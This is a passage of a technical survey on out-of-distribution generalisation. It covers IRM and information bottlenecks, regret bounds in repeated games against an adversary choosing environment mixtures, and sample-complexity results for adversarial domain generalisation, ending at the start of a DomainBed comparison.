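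"Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization" proves that, for linear classification with fully informative invariant features, an information bottleneck works even if the environmental features take values not seen in training. The invariant features must stay within their training range, with a gap between the classes. In training, the environmental features must be a linear function of the invariant ones plus continuous, bounded noise. If the invariant features are only partially informative, IRM's constraint is needed as well as the bottleneck, and the paper's theorem for linear regression requires more than 2d environments, where d is the number of inputs.

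Their experiments with image datasets fit this division fairly well:

| Test accuracy | Pooled ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, fully informative digits | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured MNIST, original version | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Wildlife cameras | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO photographs | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

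However, the bottleneck doesn't rule out the predictor in Theorem 6.1. That predictor's outputs match those of the invariant predictor on all but a few training inputs in a million, so the two predictors' outputs usually have almost the same entropy and variance. The linear proofs work because a linear classifier can't ignore a feature inside the balls and use it outside them. Ahuja and colleagues say that the non-linear case would first require recovering the underlying features from the inputs, and that known methods for this need strong assumptions.

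### Limiting how the predictor can change

Another response is to restrict the class of predictors. According to *Engression* (2023), theoretical understanding of extrapolation with non-linear models is "quite limited", and existing results assume, for instance, that the function is linear beyond the training data or is a sum of separate functions of each input. Such a sum couldn't reproduce the two-rule predictor, whose rule depends on all the environmental features jointly. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) treats a new input as a known input plus a difference. It assumes that the prediction is an inner product of one function of the known input and another of the difference, so the learner can make accurate predictions for new combinations of the two.

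Smoothness is a weaker restriction. It would rule out a sudden switch at the edge of a ball, but a predictor could still change gradually from one rule to the other over a longer distance. So the conditions in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) combine how smooth the data-generating function is, how far the new inputs lie outside the training data, and how strongly the shift affects them.

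All these restrictions have to hold for the problem as well as the predictor. If the right rule isn't additive, for example, forcing the predictor to be additive will cause errors of its own.

### Recovering the hidden features

In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) pursue an approach that Ahuja and colleagues left open. Their method, *iCaRL*, recovers the hidden features from the inputs, tests which ones cause the label, and then trains a classifier on those alone. They prove that, with infinite data, this classifier is optimal in the worst case across all environments that fit their causal model.

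The guarantee needs many more assumptions than IRM's objective. No hidden variables outside the model can influence both the features and the label. The features, given the label and environment, must follow an exponential-family distribution, a broad class that includes the Gaussian. If k numbers describe how this distribution varies, the data must include at least k + 1 suitably different combinations of label and environment. Each feature contributes at least two of these numbers, so the requirement again grows linearly with the number of features. With 103 features and two labels, the learner needs at least 207 combinations, which take at least 104 environments.

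This doesn't contradict Theorem 6.1, because the Gaussian model violates the condition on variation. Its invariant features have the same variance for every label and environment, so they don't vary in enough ways for the proof to identify them.

In a synthetic test with a non-linear mixture, the mean squared error in a shifted environment was 221 for pooled ERM, 150 for IRM and 28 for iCaRL. All three did worse than always predicting zero, which would have had an error of about 1 because the label had a variance of 1.

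Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, require less by limiting the shifts they consider. They assume that the inputs are generated from hidden variables that follow a linear causal model, and that an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its inputs, can recover those variables up to a linear transformation and a constant. They then fit a robust linear predictor to the recovered variables, so the same linear rule applies throughout the hidden space.

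The paper proves a bound on the risk for shifts up to a chosen strength, and describes it as the first such guarantee for non-linear settings in this line of work. The bound covers multiples of the shifts seen in training, including stronger ones. If no training environment shifts a hidden variable in some direction, the bound does not cover test-time shifts in that direction, whatever the chosen strength.

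## Whether to score one worst test or a long run of tests

Most of the failures in the last few sections occur in a test environment built to hurt the predictor, usually by reversing a correlation. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed several of these environments, but in their 2021 paper they object that scoring a method by one such test is often too conservative. They accept it for safety-critical uses, where a tiny mistake can be fatal. In other uses, they argue, people want good worst-case performance as a precaution, not because they expect an opponent to pick the environment. They also object that many papers test on a single, unreasonably difficult shift. In the DomainBed experiments, which averaged over several choices of test environment, no method beat pooled ERM.

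Worst-case scoring also gives a learner no reason to adapt. Suppose the label is always 0 at hospital 1 and always 2 at hospital 2, and the learner must predict one number for every patient, with squared error as the loss. Predicting 1 gives the lowest maximum error. If the patients then come from hospital 1 week after week, the learner should move its prediction towards 0. But a learner that minimises only the worst-case error stays at 1, because the next patients could still come from hospital 2.

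### The repeated game

Rosenfeld and colleagues replace the single test with T rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner picks a predictor f_t.
2. The adversary sees it and picks weights q_t, which define a mixture of E known environments.
3. The learner suffers the risk of f_t in that mixture, and can use what it now knows about the mixture in later rounds.

The learner starts untrained. To represent ordinary domain generalisation, the adversary plays each training environment once before the real test begins.

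The score is *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single predictor chosen in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_{q_t}(f_t) \;-\; \min_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_{q_t}(f)$$

In these three rounds with the two hospitals, the learner first guesses 1, then uses pooled ERM, which here means predicting the average of all past labels.

| Round | Test environment | Prediction | Learner's loss | Loss of always predicting 1 |
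|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Hospital 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | Even mixture | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 6 | 3 |

Always predicting 1 is the best fixed choice for this sequence, so the regret is 3. The learner loses 1 in round 3, but no prediction could have done better, so this loss adds nothing to the regret.

Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks to zero. In the long run, the learner then does at least as well on average as the best single predictor chosen with knowledge of the whole sequence. If the environments are random draws from a meta-distribution, that predictor approaches the one with the lowest mean risk. If the sequence is adversarial enough that the invariant predictor is the best fixed choice, the learner matches the invariant predictor's performance. The learner doesn't need advance information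 about which case applies.

Without the subtraction, the adversary would play the most harmful environment every time, and the learner could do no better than repeat the min-max predictor.

### Regret against mixtures

Online-learning researchers call the strategy in the table *follow-the-leader*. In each round, it uses the predictor with the lowest total loss so far, which is pooled ERM with equal weight on every past round.

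In the hospital example, its regret has a simple exact formula. If m_t is the average label in round t and c_t is the prediction, then

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{(m_t - c_t)^2}{t}$$

The three rounds in the table contribute 1, 2 and 0. A late mistake adds little regret because the best fixed predictor faces the same environment, and by then one more environment hardly changes that predictor. The adversary can always choose a hospital whose label is at least 1 away from the prediction, but no label is more than 2 away. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T grows like log T. After 1,000 rounds against the harshest adversary, pooled ERM's regret is therefore between about 7.5 and 30, or at most 0.03 per round.

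Pooled ERM's regret is also of order log T whenever the risks have bounded slopes and are *strongly convex*, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere at least as fast as some fixed parabola. This holds even if the adversary can choose any losses of this kind.

One might expect a learner to do better against an adversary that can only mix E environments, all of them known to the learner. Theorem 1 shows that the rate doesn't improve. Let β be the predictor's parameters, and let σ_min and σ_max be the lowest and highest curvature of the risks. If both sides play as well as possible, the regret exceeds

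$$\frac{g^2\,\sigma_{\min}}{16\,\sigma_{\max}^2}\,\log T, \qquad \text{where } g = \min_\beta \max_q \|\nabla R_q(\beta)\|$$

In the proof, the adversary can add regret of order 1/t in round t whatever the learner does. If the learner strays from the current leader, the adversary plays the average of all past environments, for which the leader is the best choice. If the learner stays close to the leader, the adversary plays an environment in which the risk slopes steeply at that point, so that a different predictor would have been better in hindsight.

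### What g measures

For any predictor, the adversary chooses the mixture in which a small change to the parameters would reduce the risk fastest. The learner's safest predictor makes this slope as small as possible. The quantity g is the slope that remains, so the adversary can guarantee a slope of at least g whichever predictor the learner chooses.

In the hospital example, the safest prediction is 1. The slope there has magnitude 2 at both hospitals, so g = 2. Both curvatures are also 2, so the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.125 log T. After 1,000 rounds this is about 0.9, while the upper bound for pooled ERM is 30. The two bounds grow at the same rate, but the upper bound is about 35 times the lower one.

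The number of environments doesn't appear in the bound. Adding a third hospital whose labels are always 1 changes nothing, because its slopes lie between those of the other two. If the labels at the original two hospitals were ten times closer together, both bounds would shrink a hundredfold.

If one predictor is optimal in every environment, all the slopes are zero at that predictor, so g = 0 and the theorem no longer implies any regret. A learner that knows the environments can play that predictor from the start. Pooled ERM finds it after one round and adds no regret after that, because each environment's risk is strongly convex and so has a single minimum, which all the environments share.

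g can be nonzero even when an invariant predictor exists. In the example with the cause X₁ and the effect X₂, the best linear rule uses X₂ and gives it a different weight in each training environment. If the learner may use only X₁, the best rule is the same everywhere and g = 0. The learner then has no regret, but it is compared only with other rules that use X₁ alone, even though rules using X₂ would have much lower errors in the training environments.

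### Extrapolated mixtures

Rosenfeld and colleagues then allow weights as low as −b, as in risk extrapolation. Their Theorem 2 shows that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in this game, even with only two environments whose risks are known and strongly convex:

$$R_1(\beta) = \beta^2, \qquad R_2(\beta) = \beta^4 + \frac{\beta^2}{2b}$$

Take b = 1. With weights of 2 and −1, the combined loss is 1.5β² − β⁴, which rises at first and then falls without limit. Subtracting one convex function from another has destroyed the convexity. The adversary chooses its weights after seeing β:

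| Learner's choice | Weights | Learner's loss | Loss at β = 0 | Loss at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β strictly between −1 and 1 | 2 and −1 | At least 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Any other β | 1 and 0 | At least 1 | 0 | 4 |

If the learner plays between −1 and 1 in more than half of the rounds, then always choosing β = 2 would have given a total loss below −3T, while the learner's total loss is at least zero. Otherwise, the learner has a loss of at least 1 in at least half of the rounds, while always choosing β = 0 would have given a total loss of zero. Either way, the regret is at least T/2. Randomising doesn't help, because the adversary sees the number the learner actually plays.

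### A sequence fixed in advance

Theorem 3 shows that achieving sublinear regret is still NP-hard against a weaker adversary that must choose the whole sequence before the first round.

The proof uses stable sets in networks, which are groups of nodes with no links among them. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and 0 elsewhere, and let β spread a total weight of 1 over the nodes. Motzkin and Straus proved that the minimum of βᵀ(I + A)β is 1 divided by the size of the largest stable set. For three nodes in a line, the largest stable set is the two ends, and putting half of the weight on each gives the minimum of ½.

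The adversary can construct this function by subtracting one strongly convex risk from another, and it plays the function in every round. A learner with sublinear regret would eventually reveal the size of the network's largest stable set to within a factor of two, which no polynomial-time algorithm can do for every network unless P = NP. Since the learner knows the function from the start, it has nothing to learn about the environments, and the only difficulty is finding the minimum.

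Against ordinary mixtures, the learner only has to minimise a convex function in each round, which is computationally efficient. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the computational gap between interpolation and extrapolation exponential, but NP-hardness alone shows only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, assuming P ≠ NP.

By Theorem 4, even unlimited computing power wouldn't bring the regret below order √T. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this with a problem about combining experts' forecasts, where one of the risks changes with the forecasts from round to round. An invented example gives the same rate with three fixed environments. The risks are β² + β, β² − β and 2β², with β between −1 and 1. Weights of 2, 0 and −1 give a loss of 2β, and weights of 0, 2 and −1 give −2β. Before the game, the adversary tosses a coin for each round to choose between these losses, so any learner has an expected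 total loss of zero. But one of the losses will usually come up more often than the other, so the best fixed β in hindsight has an average total loss of about −1.6√T. The expected regret is therefore about 1.6√T, or 160 after 10,000 rounds.

### Why the noise is needed

Plain pooled ERM does much worse than √T in this example if the adversary schedules the losses β, −2β, 2β, −2β and so on (the first comes from weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −1). After each round, pooled ERM picks the β with the lowest total loss so far, which is always the end of the range with the highest loss in the next round. It therefore loses 2 in every round after the first, while staying at zero would have given no loss at all. The adversary can prepare this schedule in advance because pooled ERM is deterministic.

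Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, prove that no deterministic algorithm achieves sublinear regret for non-convex losses in general. They also prove that a noisy version of pooled ERM, *follow-the-perturbed-leader*, attains the √T rate. The learner draws a random vector s and plays

$$\beta_t = \arg\min_\beta \; \Big[\sum_{i<t} R_{q_i}(\beta) - s\cdot\beta\Big]$$

More noise makes the choices change less between rounds but also makes each choice worse. Balancing the two effects gives expected regret of order √T if the parameters and the slopes of the losses are bounded. The previous best bound for this method was of order T^(2/3). If the learner draws fresh noise each round, the guarantee also holds against an adversary that reacts to past choices, but not against the one in Theorem 2, which sees the current choice.

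The result assumes an *optimisation oracle*, a routine that finds a nearly exact minimum of a non-convex function. Theorem 3 shows that finding this minimum can be intractable, so all the computational difficulty lies in the step assigned to the oracle.

### What "minimax-optimal" covers

In the published version's abstract, Rosenfeld and colleagues describe ERM, "possibly with added structured noise", as minimax-optimal for both interpolation and extrapolation. The claim is about how fast cumulative regret grows on the worst sequence. No algorithm can beat a rate of log T against mixtures, or √T against extrapolated mixtures fixed in advance. Pooled ERM attains the log T rate, and its noisy version attains √T with the help of an oracle.

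Other algorithms can match ERM's order of regret. According to *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and Zhang, 2025), gradient descent with suitable step sizes also has regret of order log T for strongly convex losses. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the best possible rate is √T.

Strong convexity rules out error rates, which most examples in earlier sections used. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a case with two predictors, "always 0" and "always 1". If the labels alternate, starting with 1, and ERM breaks ties in favour of 0, ERM is wrong in every round, while each fixed predictor is wrong about half the time.

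The same thing can happen with the two cow predictors, A (10% error everywhere) and B (2% error in ordinary environments and 60% in reversed ones). An adversary plays an ordinary environment whenever A has the lower total error so far, and a reversed one whenever B does or the two are tied. This produces a repeating cycle of 29 rounds, four of them reversed. Pooled ERM averages 16.9% error, compared with 10% for either predictor used throughout. The log T guarantee also does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex in their parameters.

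The result also assumes that the learner retrains after every environment and knows that environment's risks exactly, so it doesn't apply to a company that trains a model once and ships it to 1,000 clinics. Corollary 1 of the 2021 paper covers the next single round, but it gives the increase in cumulative regret, which is of order 1/t after t environments, rather than the error in that round. In round 1,000 of the hospital example, predicting 1 gives an error of 1 at hospital 1, where predicting 0 would have given none, yet cumulative regret rises by only 0.001.

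### Low regret with a hospital that always loses

ERM is optimal in terms of regret even though it earlier preferred a hypothesis that was no better than chance in half of the environments. This is possible because regret compares total losses, which don't show whether the same failure keeps repeating indefinitely.

Suppose nine rounds in every ten are at hospital 1 and the tenth is at hospital 2. Pooled ERM settles near 0.2, the best fixed prediction, and its regret per round goes to zero. Its error is about 0.04 at hospital 1 and 3.24 at hospital 2. If every hospital requires an error of at most 1, pooled ERM fails on every visit to hospital 2. Always predicting 1 meets the limit at both hospitals, but its average loss is 1, against 0.36 for pooled ERM, so scoring by regret favours pooled ERM.

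Dwork and colleagues (2026) impose this kind of limit by comparing the learner only with predictors whose error is low enough in every training environment. A rate for cumulative regret doesn't show whether pooled ERM returns such a predictor.

### Mistakes that can't be averaged away

Sublinear regret permits any number of catastrophic mistakes, provided that they become rarer. A learner that makes such a mistake in √T of T rounds makes 1,000 of them in a million rounds, and its average regret still goes to zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that the usual goal of sublinear regret implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round instead of adding up losses, and require the learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach that of a human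 mentor.

They prove that, in general, an algorithm must keep asking the mentor for help or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. If the mentor's policy belongs to a simple enough class, and what is safe for one input is probably safe for similar ones, an algorithm can approach the mentor's performance while asking less and less often. Rosenfeld and colleagues don't dispute the basic point, since they offer regret as a supplement to the single worst test rather than a replacement for it.

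*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise for repeated games with linear losses. If the learner sees the loss of every option, known algorithms can keep its total loss at most a constant above that of one chosen safe strategy, with regret of order √T against all others over T rounds. One such algorithm stays close to the safe strategy at first, and doubles the weight on a more adaptive one each time the safe strategy does badly. In domain generalisation, the invariant predictor might serve as the safe strategy. This would limit the learner's total extra loss relative to that predictor, but the learner could still incur all of it in one environment.

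### Labels that come late or never

The game reveals each environment's risks before the next round, but in medicine the labels often take longer. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, lists typical delays for deployed clinical AI systems: days to weeks to confirm sepsis, and months for referral results after eye screening. The labels may also be misleading. If a warning prompts earlier treatment and the patient stays well, the warning may look like a false alarm in the record.

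Delay alone doesn't make regret linear. For strongly convex losses, Qiu and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is of order

$$\log T + \min\big(u\log T,\ \sqrt{D}\big)$$

where u is the largest number of rounds still awaiting feedback at any time, and D is the sum of all the delays. With 1,000 rounds and a delay of 30 rounds each, this is about 180 before constants, compared with 7 without delay. But if one environment in ten never reports back, D grows like T² and the bound grows in proportion to T, so it no longer guarantees that the learner improves. Clinics that can't afford to record outcomes would be among those that never report.

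### Environments with negative probabilities

The hardness results for extrapolation depend on mixtures that may not be probability distributions. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a regression task that produces the two risks in Theorem 2. With b = 1, its second environment contains two kinds of example, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and neither occurs in the first environment. A weight of 2 on the first environment and −1 on the second gives these examples probabilities of −1/3 and −2/3. This is why the table shows a squared error of −10, even though a squared error can't be negative.

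The problem extends beyond this one task, because the game assumes that each example's loss is strongly convex in the parameters. If the curvature has a common lower limit, averaging these losses over any real distribution gives a strongly convex risk. Pooled ERM therefore keeps its log T rate, without noise or an oracle, if the slopes are also bounded and every extrapolated mixture is a real distribution. Under these limits on curvature and slope, the linear regret, the NP-hardness and the √T bound all come from mixtures that are not real distributions, which no set of patients could follow.

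Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted sum need not be a distribution, and treat it as a reweighting of risks instead. Since ERM is optimal in their game but often fails in practice, they also conclude that reweighting the training environments may be the wrong way to describe extrapolation to new ones. They suggest that other restrictions on the adversary could allow stronger guarantees.

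## What can be promised when nothing links the new environment to the old

Every guarantee so far relies on a link between the training environments and the new one, such as a shared meta-distribution, an invariant relation between features and label, or a limit on how much the new environment can differ from the old ones. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues assume no such link and let an adversary choose both the training environments and the new one.

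The goal of serving remote populations that supply no training data comes from Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Representation via Representations*. They trained a network to produce features that are useful for diagnosis but don't reveal which hospital a patient came from. Their worst-case guarantee also depends on a link between the new environment and the old, because it covers only new populations close enough to the training ones by a particular measure of distance.

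### Why an absolute guarantee is impossible

Suppose two diagnostic rules agree on every patient at the training hospitals and disagree on every patient at a new clinic. Both rules have the same error at each hospital, so no amount of hospital data can show which is better at the clinic. Whichever rule the learner picks could be wrong about every patient there, while the other is right about every one.

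It doesn't help to know that the class contains a perfect predictor for all hospitals and the clinic, because either rule could be that predictor.

### Doing no worse than the worst survivor

Dwork and colleagues therefore ask for something relative. The user sets an error limit β, and the *strict benchmark* 𝓑 contains every predictor in the class whose error is at most β in all the training environments. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner has to return a predictor f̂ that satisfies

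$$R_{e'}(\hat f) \;\le\; \max_{f\in\mathcal{B}} R_{e'}(f) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every environment } e'$$

where ε is a small allowance. They call this task *adversarial domain generalisation*.

Regret compares the learner with the best fixed predictor, whereas this promise compares it with the worst member of the benchmark. The standard is low because, without a link to the new environment, the training data give no reason to prefer one member to another. Any member of the benchmark meets this standard automatically, so the learner only needs to find one.

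In an invented example, three predictors read scans from three hospitals. Hospitals 1 and 2 use the same scanner, and the limit is β = 20%.

| Predictor relies on | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | New clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Lesion and age | 9% | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Scanner mark | 2% | 2% | 24% | 60% |

The scanner-based predictor exceeds the limit at hospital 3, so the benchmark contains only the other two predictors. The learner's error at the clinic is then guaranteed to be at most 13% + ε, which is an informative bound. Pooled ERM would violate this guarantee because it would choose the scanner-based predictor, which has the lowest average error, at 9.3%.

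Without hospital 3, all three predictors stay within the limit, and the promise becomes 60% + ε, which is worse than guessing. The learner can't use the promise to tell these two cases apart, because the last column of the table is unknown during training. A user who deploys the predictor at the clinic still needs some other reason to believe the training hospitals were varied enough.

### What the promise costs

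The benchmark could be empty if β is too low. Dwork and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the class contains a predictor with an error of at most α, for some α below β, in every training environment. This predictor doesn't have to work in the new one. (Here α is an error rate, unlike the margin α in their 2025 paper.)

Let d be the VC dimension of the class and E, as before, the number of training environments. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of labelled examples needed for the hardest classes is

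$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\; E\,\big(d + \log(1/\delta)\big)$$

The lower bound requires β, ε and δ to be below one quarter and d to be at least 10 log E. The allowance ε doesn't appear in the formula, so accepting another 20 percentage points of error at the clinic doesn't lower the bound for the hardest problems.

The *relaxed benchmark* also admits predictors that exceed β in up to a share γ of the training environments. For γ between 1/E and one quarter, the cost becomes

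$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\big(d + \log(1/\delta)\big)$$

With α = 10%, β = 20%, d = 100 and δ = 5%, the first factor is 20 and the last is about 103. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the totals are:

| Benchmark | 100 environments | 1,000 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 206,000 | 2,060,000 |
| Relaxed, γ = 1% | 206,000 | 206,000 |
| Relaxed, γ = 10% | 20,600 | 20,600 |

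The paper's abstract describes a drop from order dE to order d when predictors need to do well in only 99% of environments. This treats 1/γ as a constant, where γ is the fraction of environments in which a predictor may do poorly. At γ = 1% that constant is 100, so the saving appears only with many more than 100 environments.

Lowering β from 20% to 12% makes the benchmark smaller and the guarantee stronger, but raises the first factor from 20 to 300.

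### Why every environment adds to the bill

The lower bound comes from problems in which each wrong predictor can be detected in only one environment. Suppose a patient's record is a list of yes-or-no test results, and each predictor repeats one of them as its diagnosis. One special test has an error of α in every environment. The others form E blocks of M tests, one block for each environment. A test in block 7 has an error slightly above β in environment 7 and α in all the others. The special test is therefore the only member of the strict benchmark.

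At the new clinic, every test result is a coin toss, and the correct diagnosis always matches the special test, so every other test is wrong half the time. When ε is below one quarter, a learner can meet its guarantee only if it has identified the special test.

Only examples from environment 7 can distinguish the special test from those in block 7. Telling an error rate of α from one of β takes on the order of β/(β − α)² examples, and finding one test among M + 1 multiplies this by log M. The learner needs this many examples from every environment, even if it decides where to sample next as it goes along. The class can contain about 2ᵈ tests, so log M is proportional to d. Pooling the data would almost hide the difference, because with 100 environments and the rates above, a wrong test has an average error of about 10.1%, compared with 10% for the special one.

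The relaxed benchmark avoids this drawback by giving a much weaker guarantee. If predictors may fail in one environment, the benchmark includes every test in the example, and the promised error at the clinic rises from ε to 50% + ε. The same happens in the scanner example if the user permits one failure in three, since the benchmark then includes the scanner-based predictor.

Dwork and colleagues suggest the relaxation for cases where some training environments may be anomalous. But an unusual hospital could be the only one that resembles the clinic, as hospital 3 shows, and we can't tell from the data which it is. Their theorem still assumes that one predictor has an error of at most α in *every* training environment. It therefore doesn't cover the earlier example of a hospital whose labels are so noisy that every predictor errs on at least 45% of cases.

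### Sampling environments like voters

For the relaxed benchmark, one of their two algorithms works much like an opinion poll:

1. Pick a training environment at random and draw a small batch of examples from it.
2. Give a strike to every predictor whose error on the batch exceeds the midpoint of α and β.
3. After enough batches, return the predictor with the fewest strikes.

The predictor with error at most α in every environment rarely gets a strike. A predictor whose error exceeds β in more than a share γ of environments gets a strike in most batches from those environments. The number of batches needed to detect such a predictor depends on γ and d but not on E, just as a national poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country.

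The other algorithm checks each predictor's average error on every group of environments whose size is one more than the permitted number of failures. For the strict benchmark, each group is a single environment. With 100 environments and γ = 10%, each group has 11 environments, and there are more than 10¹⁴ such groups. The theorem covers the number of examples but not computing time, so it doesn't establish that either algorithm is practical for a large class.

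### Why known environments are cheaper

In *multi-distribution learning*, the learner draws examples from E known environments and tries to minimise the highest error across them. In *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) showed that getting within ε of the lowest possible maximum error takes on the order of (d + E)/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and ε = 10%, the formula gives 20,000 examples for 100 environments and 110,000 for 1,000, compared with 206,000 and 2,060,000 for the strict benchmark.

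It is easiest to see why the sample requirements add instead of multiplying when labels are noiseless. The learner trains one predictor on a mixture of all the environments. If its average error is at most ε, its error is below 2ε in at least half of them. The learner tests the predictor on a few examples from each environment, sets aside the environments where it does well, and repeats the process on the rest, so about log₂ E rounds are enough. Each round needs roughly d examples for training and E for testing, ignoring the dependence on ε. But different hospitals may end up with different predictors, and nothing shows which one a new clinic should use.

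Zhang and colleagues produce a single randomised predictor for all environments, which picks a member of the class at random for each prediction. In the scanner example, choosing evenly between the lesion-based and scanner-based predictors gives errors of 6%, 6% and 17% at the three hospitals, all within the 20% limit. At the clinic, however, the error is 35%, far above the promised 13%. Averaging can therefore make a bad predictor look acceptable in the known environments, but it can still cause large errors elsewhere.

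The learner needs some of the extra examples because it must commit to one predictor. Zhang and colleagues also proved that if the output must be a single, non-random member of the class, some problems need on the order of dE/ε² examples even though the environments are known. Dwork and colleagues' bound is stronger in one respect, since it holds even when the learner may return a predictor from outside the class. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024) proved in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* that turning a randomised predictor into a deterministic one can be computationally hard even when ERM is easy.

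Classes that contain the majority vote of any of their members are an exception. Rules that compare one laboratory value with a cutoff are an example, because the majority vote of several cutoffs is another cutoff. A majority vote errs only when at least half of its members do, so its error is at most twice their average. If β is more than 2α, Dwork and colleagues can therefore use multi-distribution learning to find a member of the strict benchmark from about (d + E + log(1/δ))/(β − 2α)² examples. Containing every majority vote is a strong condition, and linear classifiers with several inputs generally don't meet it.

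Multi-distribution learning needs few examples only if the learner can choose where to sample in light of earlier results, as Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) point out in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*. With noiseless labels, a learner that fixes its sampling plan in advance needs on the order of dE/ε examples, while three rounds of sampling reduce the factor E to about √E.

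Noisy labels can also remove much of the benefit. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, studied environments that share one best classifier, with a quarter of the labels wrong at random. They allowed a separate predictor for each environment, and still found that the learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + E\,\min\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\, \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

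examples. If d is below 1/ε, this is no better than learning each environment separately. The expensive part is checking that a predictor is nearly optimal in each environment, much as the hidden-test problem requires evidence from every block.

### A few labelled patients from the clinic

A clinic might be able to label some of its own patients. Dwork and colleagues prove that in the worst case, this doesn't reduce the number of training examples needed from the hospitals until the clinic's sample reaches the order of

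$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

By then, the learner could learn from the clinic's data alone. With the earlier values and ε = 10%, the threshold is about 10,300 patients, ignoring constants. If every member of the benchmark makes no errors on the clinic's patients, the threshold falls to the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε, or about 1,030.

The proof again uses a special test whose identity the learner doesn't know, but the diagnosis at the clinic now matches that test's result only slightly more often than chance, by an amount proportional to ε. Each labelled patient therefore provides information of order ε² about which test is special. With a small sample, the learner can't rule out enough candidates to avoid checking every hospital.

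This fits an earlier result in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020), which found that with one source of training data and one target, the best achievable worst-case rates are like those from ignoring one of the two samples. But both results concern worst cases. *Help Me Help You* (2024) identifies a "strong transfer regime" in which the two samples contain complementary information, and using both allows much faster learning.

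In the scanner example without hospital 3, even 20 labelled patients from the clinic would be useful, because the scanner-based predictor would make about 12 mistakes on them and the lesion-based one about two. This problem is easy because there are only three candidates and one is much worse than the others. A clinic that can label a few patients should probably still do so, but the theory does not guarantee in general that it will then need less hospital data.

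### Fewer examples, but not fewer environments

The relaxed benchmark is also useful when environments do come from a meta-distribution. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every predictor in it has an error above β + η in at most a share

$$\gamma + C\big(\sqrt{\gamma a} + a\big)$$

of new environments. Here η is an extra error margin, C is a constant, and a is essentially the earlier bound for min-max ERM. It shrinks as E grows, at a rate set by the domain shattering dimension.

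The 2025 paper by Dwork and colleagues assumes accurate error estimates for every predictor in every training environment, which require on the order of d labelled examples from each environment, or dE in total. With the relaxed benchmark, the learner needs only about d/γ labelled examples in total.

An earlier example, with a domain shattering dimension of 5, needed about 8,200 environments. With 8,200 hospitals as the environments and the other values from this section unchanged, the strict formula requires about 17 million labelled examples. The relaxed formula with γ = 5% requires about 41,000, an average of five per hospital. But if C is 1, the bound on the share of failures is about 16% rather than 5%, because the failures permitted in training add to those that come from seeing finitely many hospitals. Reducing the total to 5% would take more hospitals and a smaller γ, which requires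 more labels.

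## Which kind of shift real data and benchmarks show

A new hospital could come from the same distribution as the training hospitals, differ from them in limited ways, or be a place where a useful correlation reverses. Which of these is most common is an empirical question. Pooled ERM should be hard to beat on average if most new environments come from the same distribution, but methods that look for invariant features should beat it easily if correlations often reverse. Pooled ERM has usually been competitive with these methods in comparisons on many datasets, though researchers disagree about why.

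### DomainBed

Before 2020, researchers tested new methods with their own choices of datasets, networks and tuning, which made fair comparison difficult. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran nine methods under the same conditions on the seven DomainBed datasets, training 45,900 networks. The conference version covers fourteen methods.

Two of the datasets are Coloured MNIST and a set of rotated digits, and the other five contain photographs and drawings. In PACS, for example, the four environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and in Terra Incognita they are four of the camera locations from Beery and colleagues. Each experiment holds out one environment for testing, so the methods train on the remaining two to five.

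Every method has settings to choose, such as the weight of IRM's penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing them is incomplete. They tried three rules:

- Choose the settings that do best on held-out examples from the training environments. This assumes that the new environment resembles them.
- Hold out each training environment in turn and choose the settings with the best average accuracy there. This assumes a meta-distribution.
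- Choose the settings that do best on examples from the test environment, trying at most 20 per method. A real learner couldn't do this, so the results are only a reference point.

| Examples used to choose settings | Pooled ERM, average | IRM, average | Best method, average | Pooled ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
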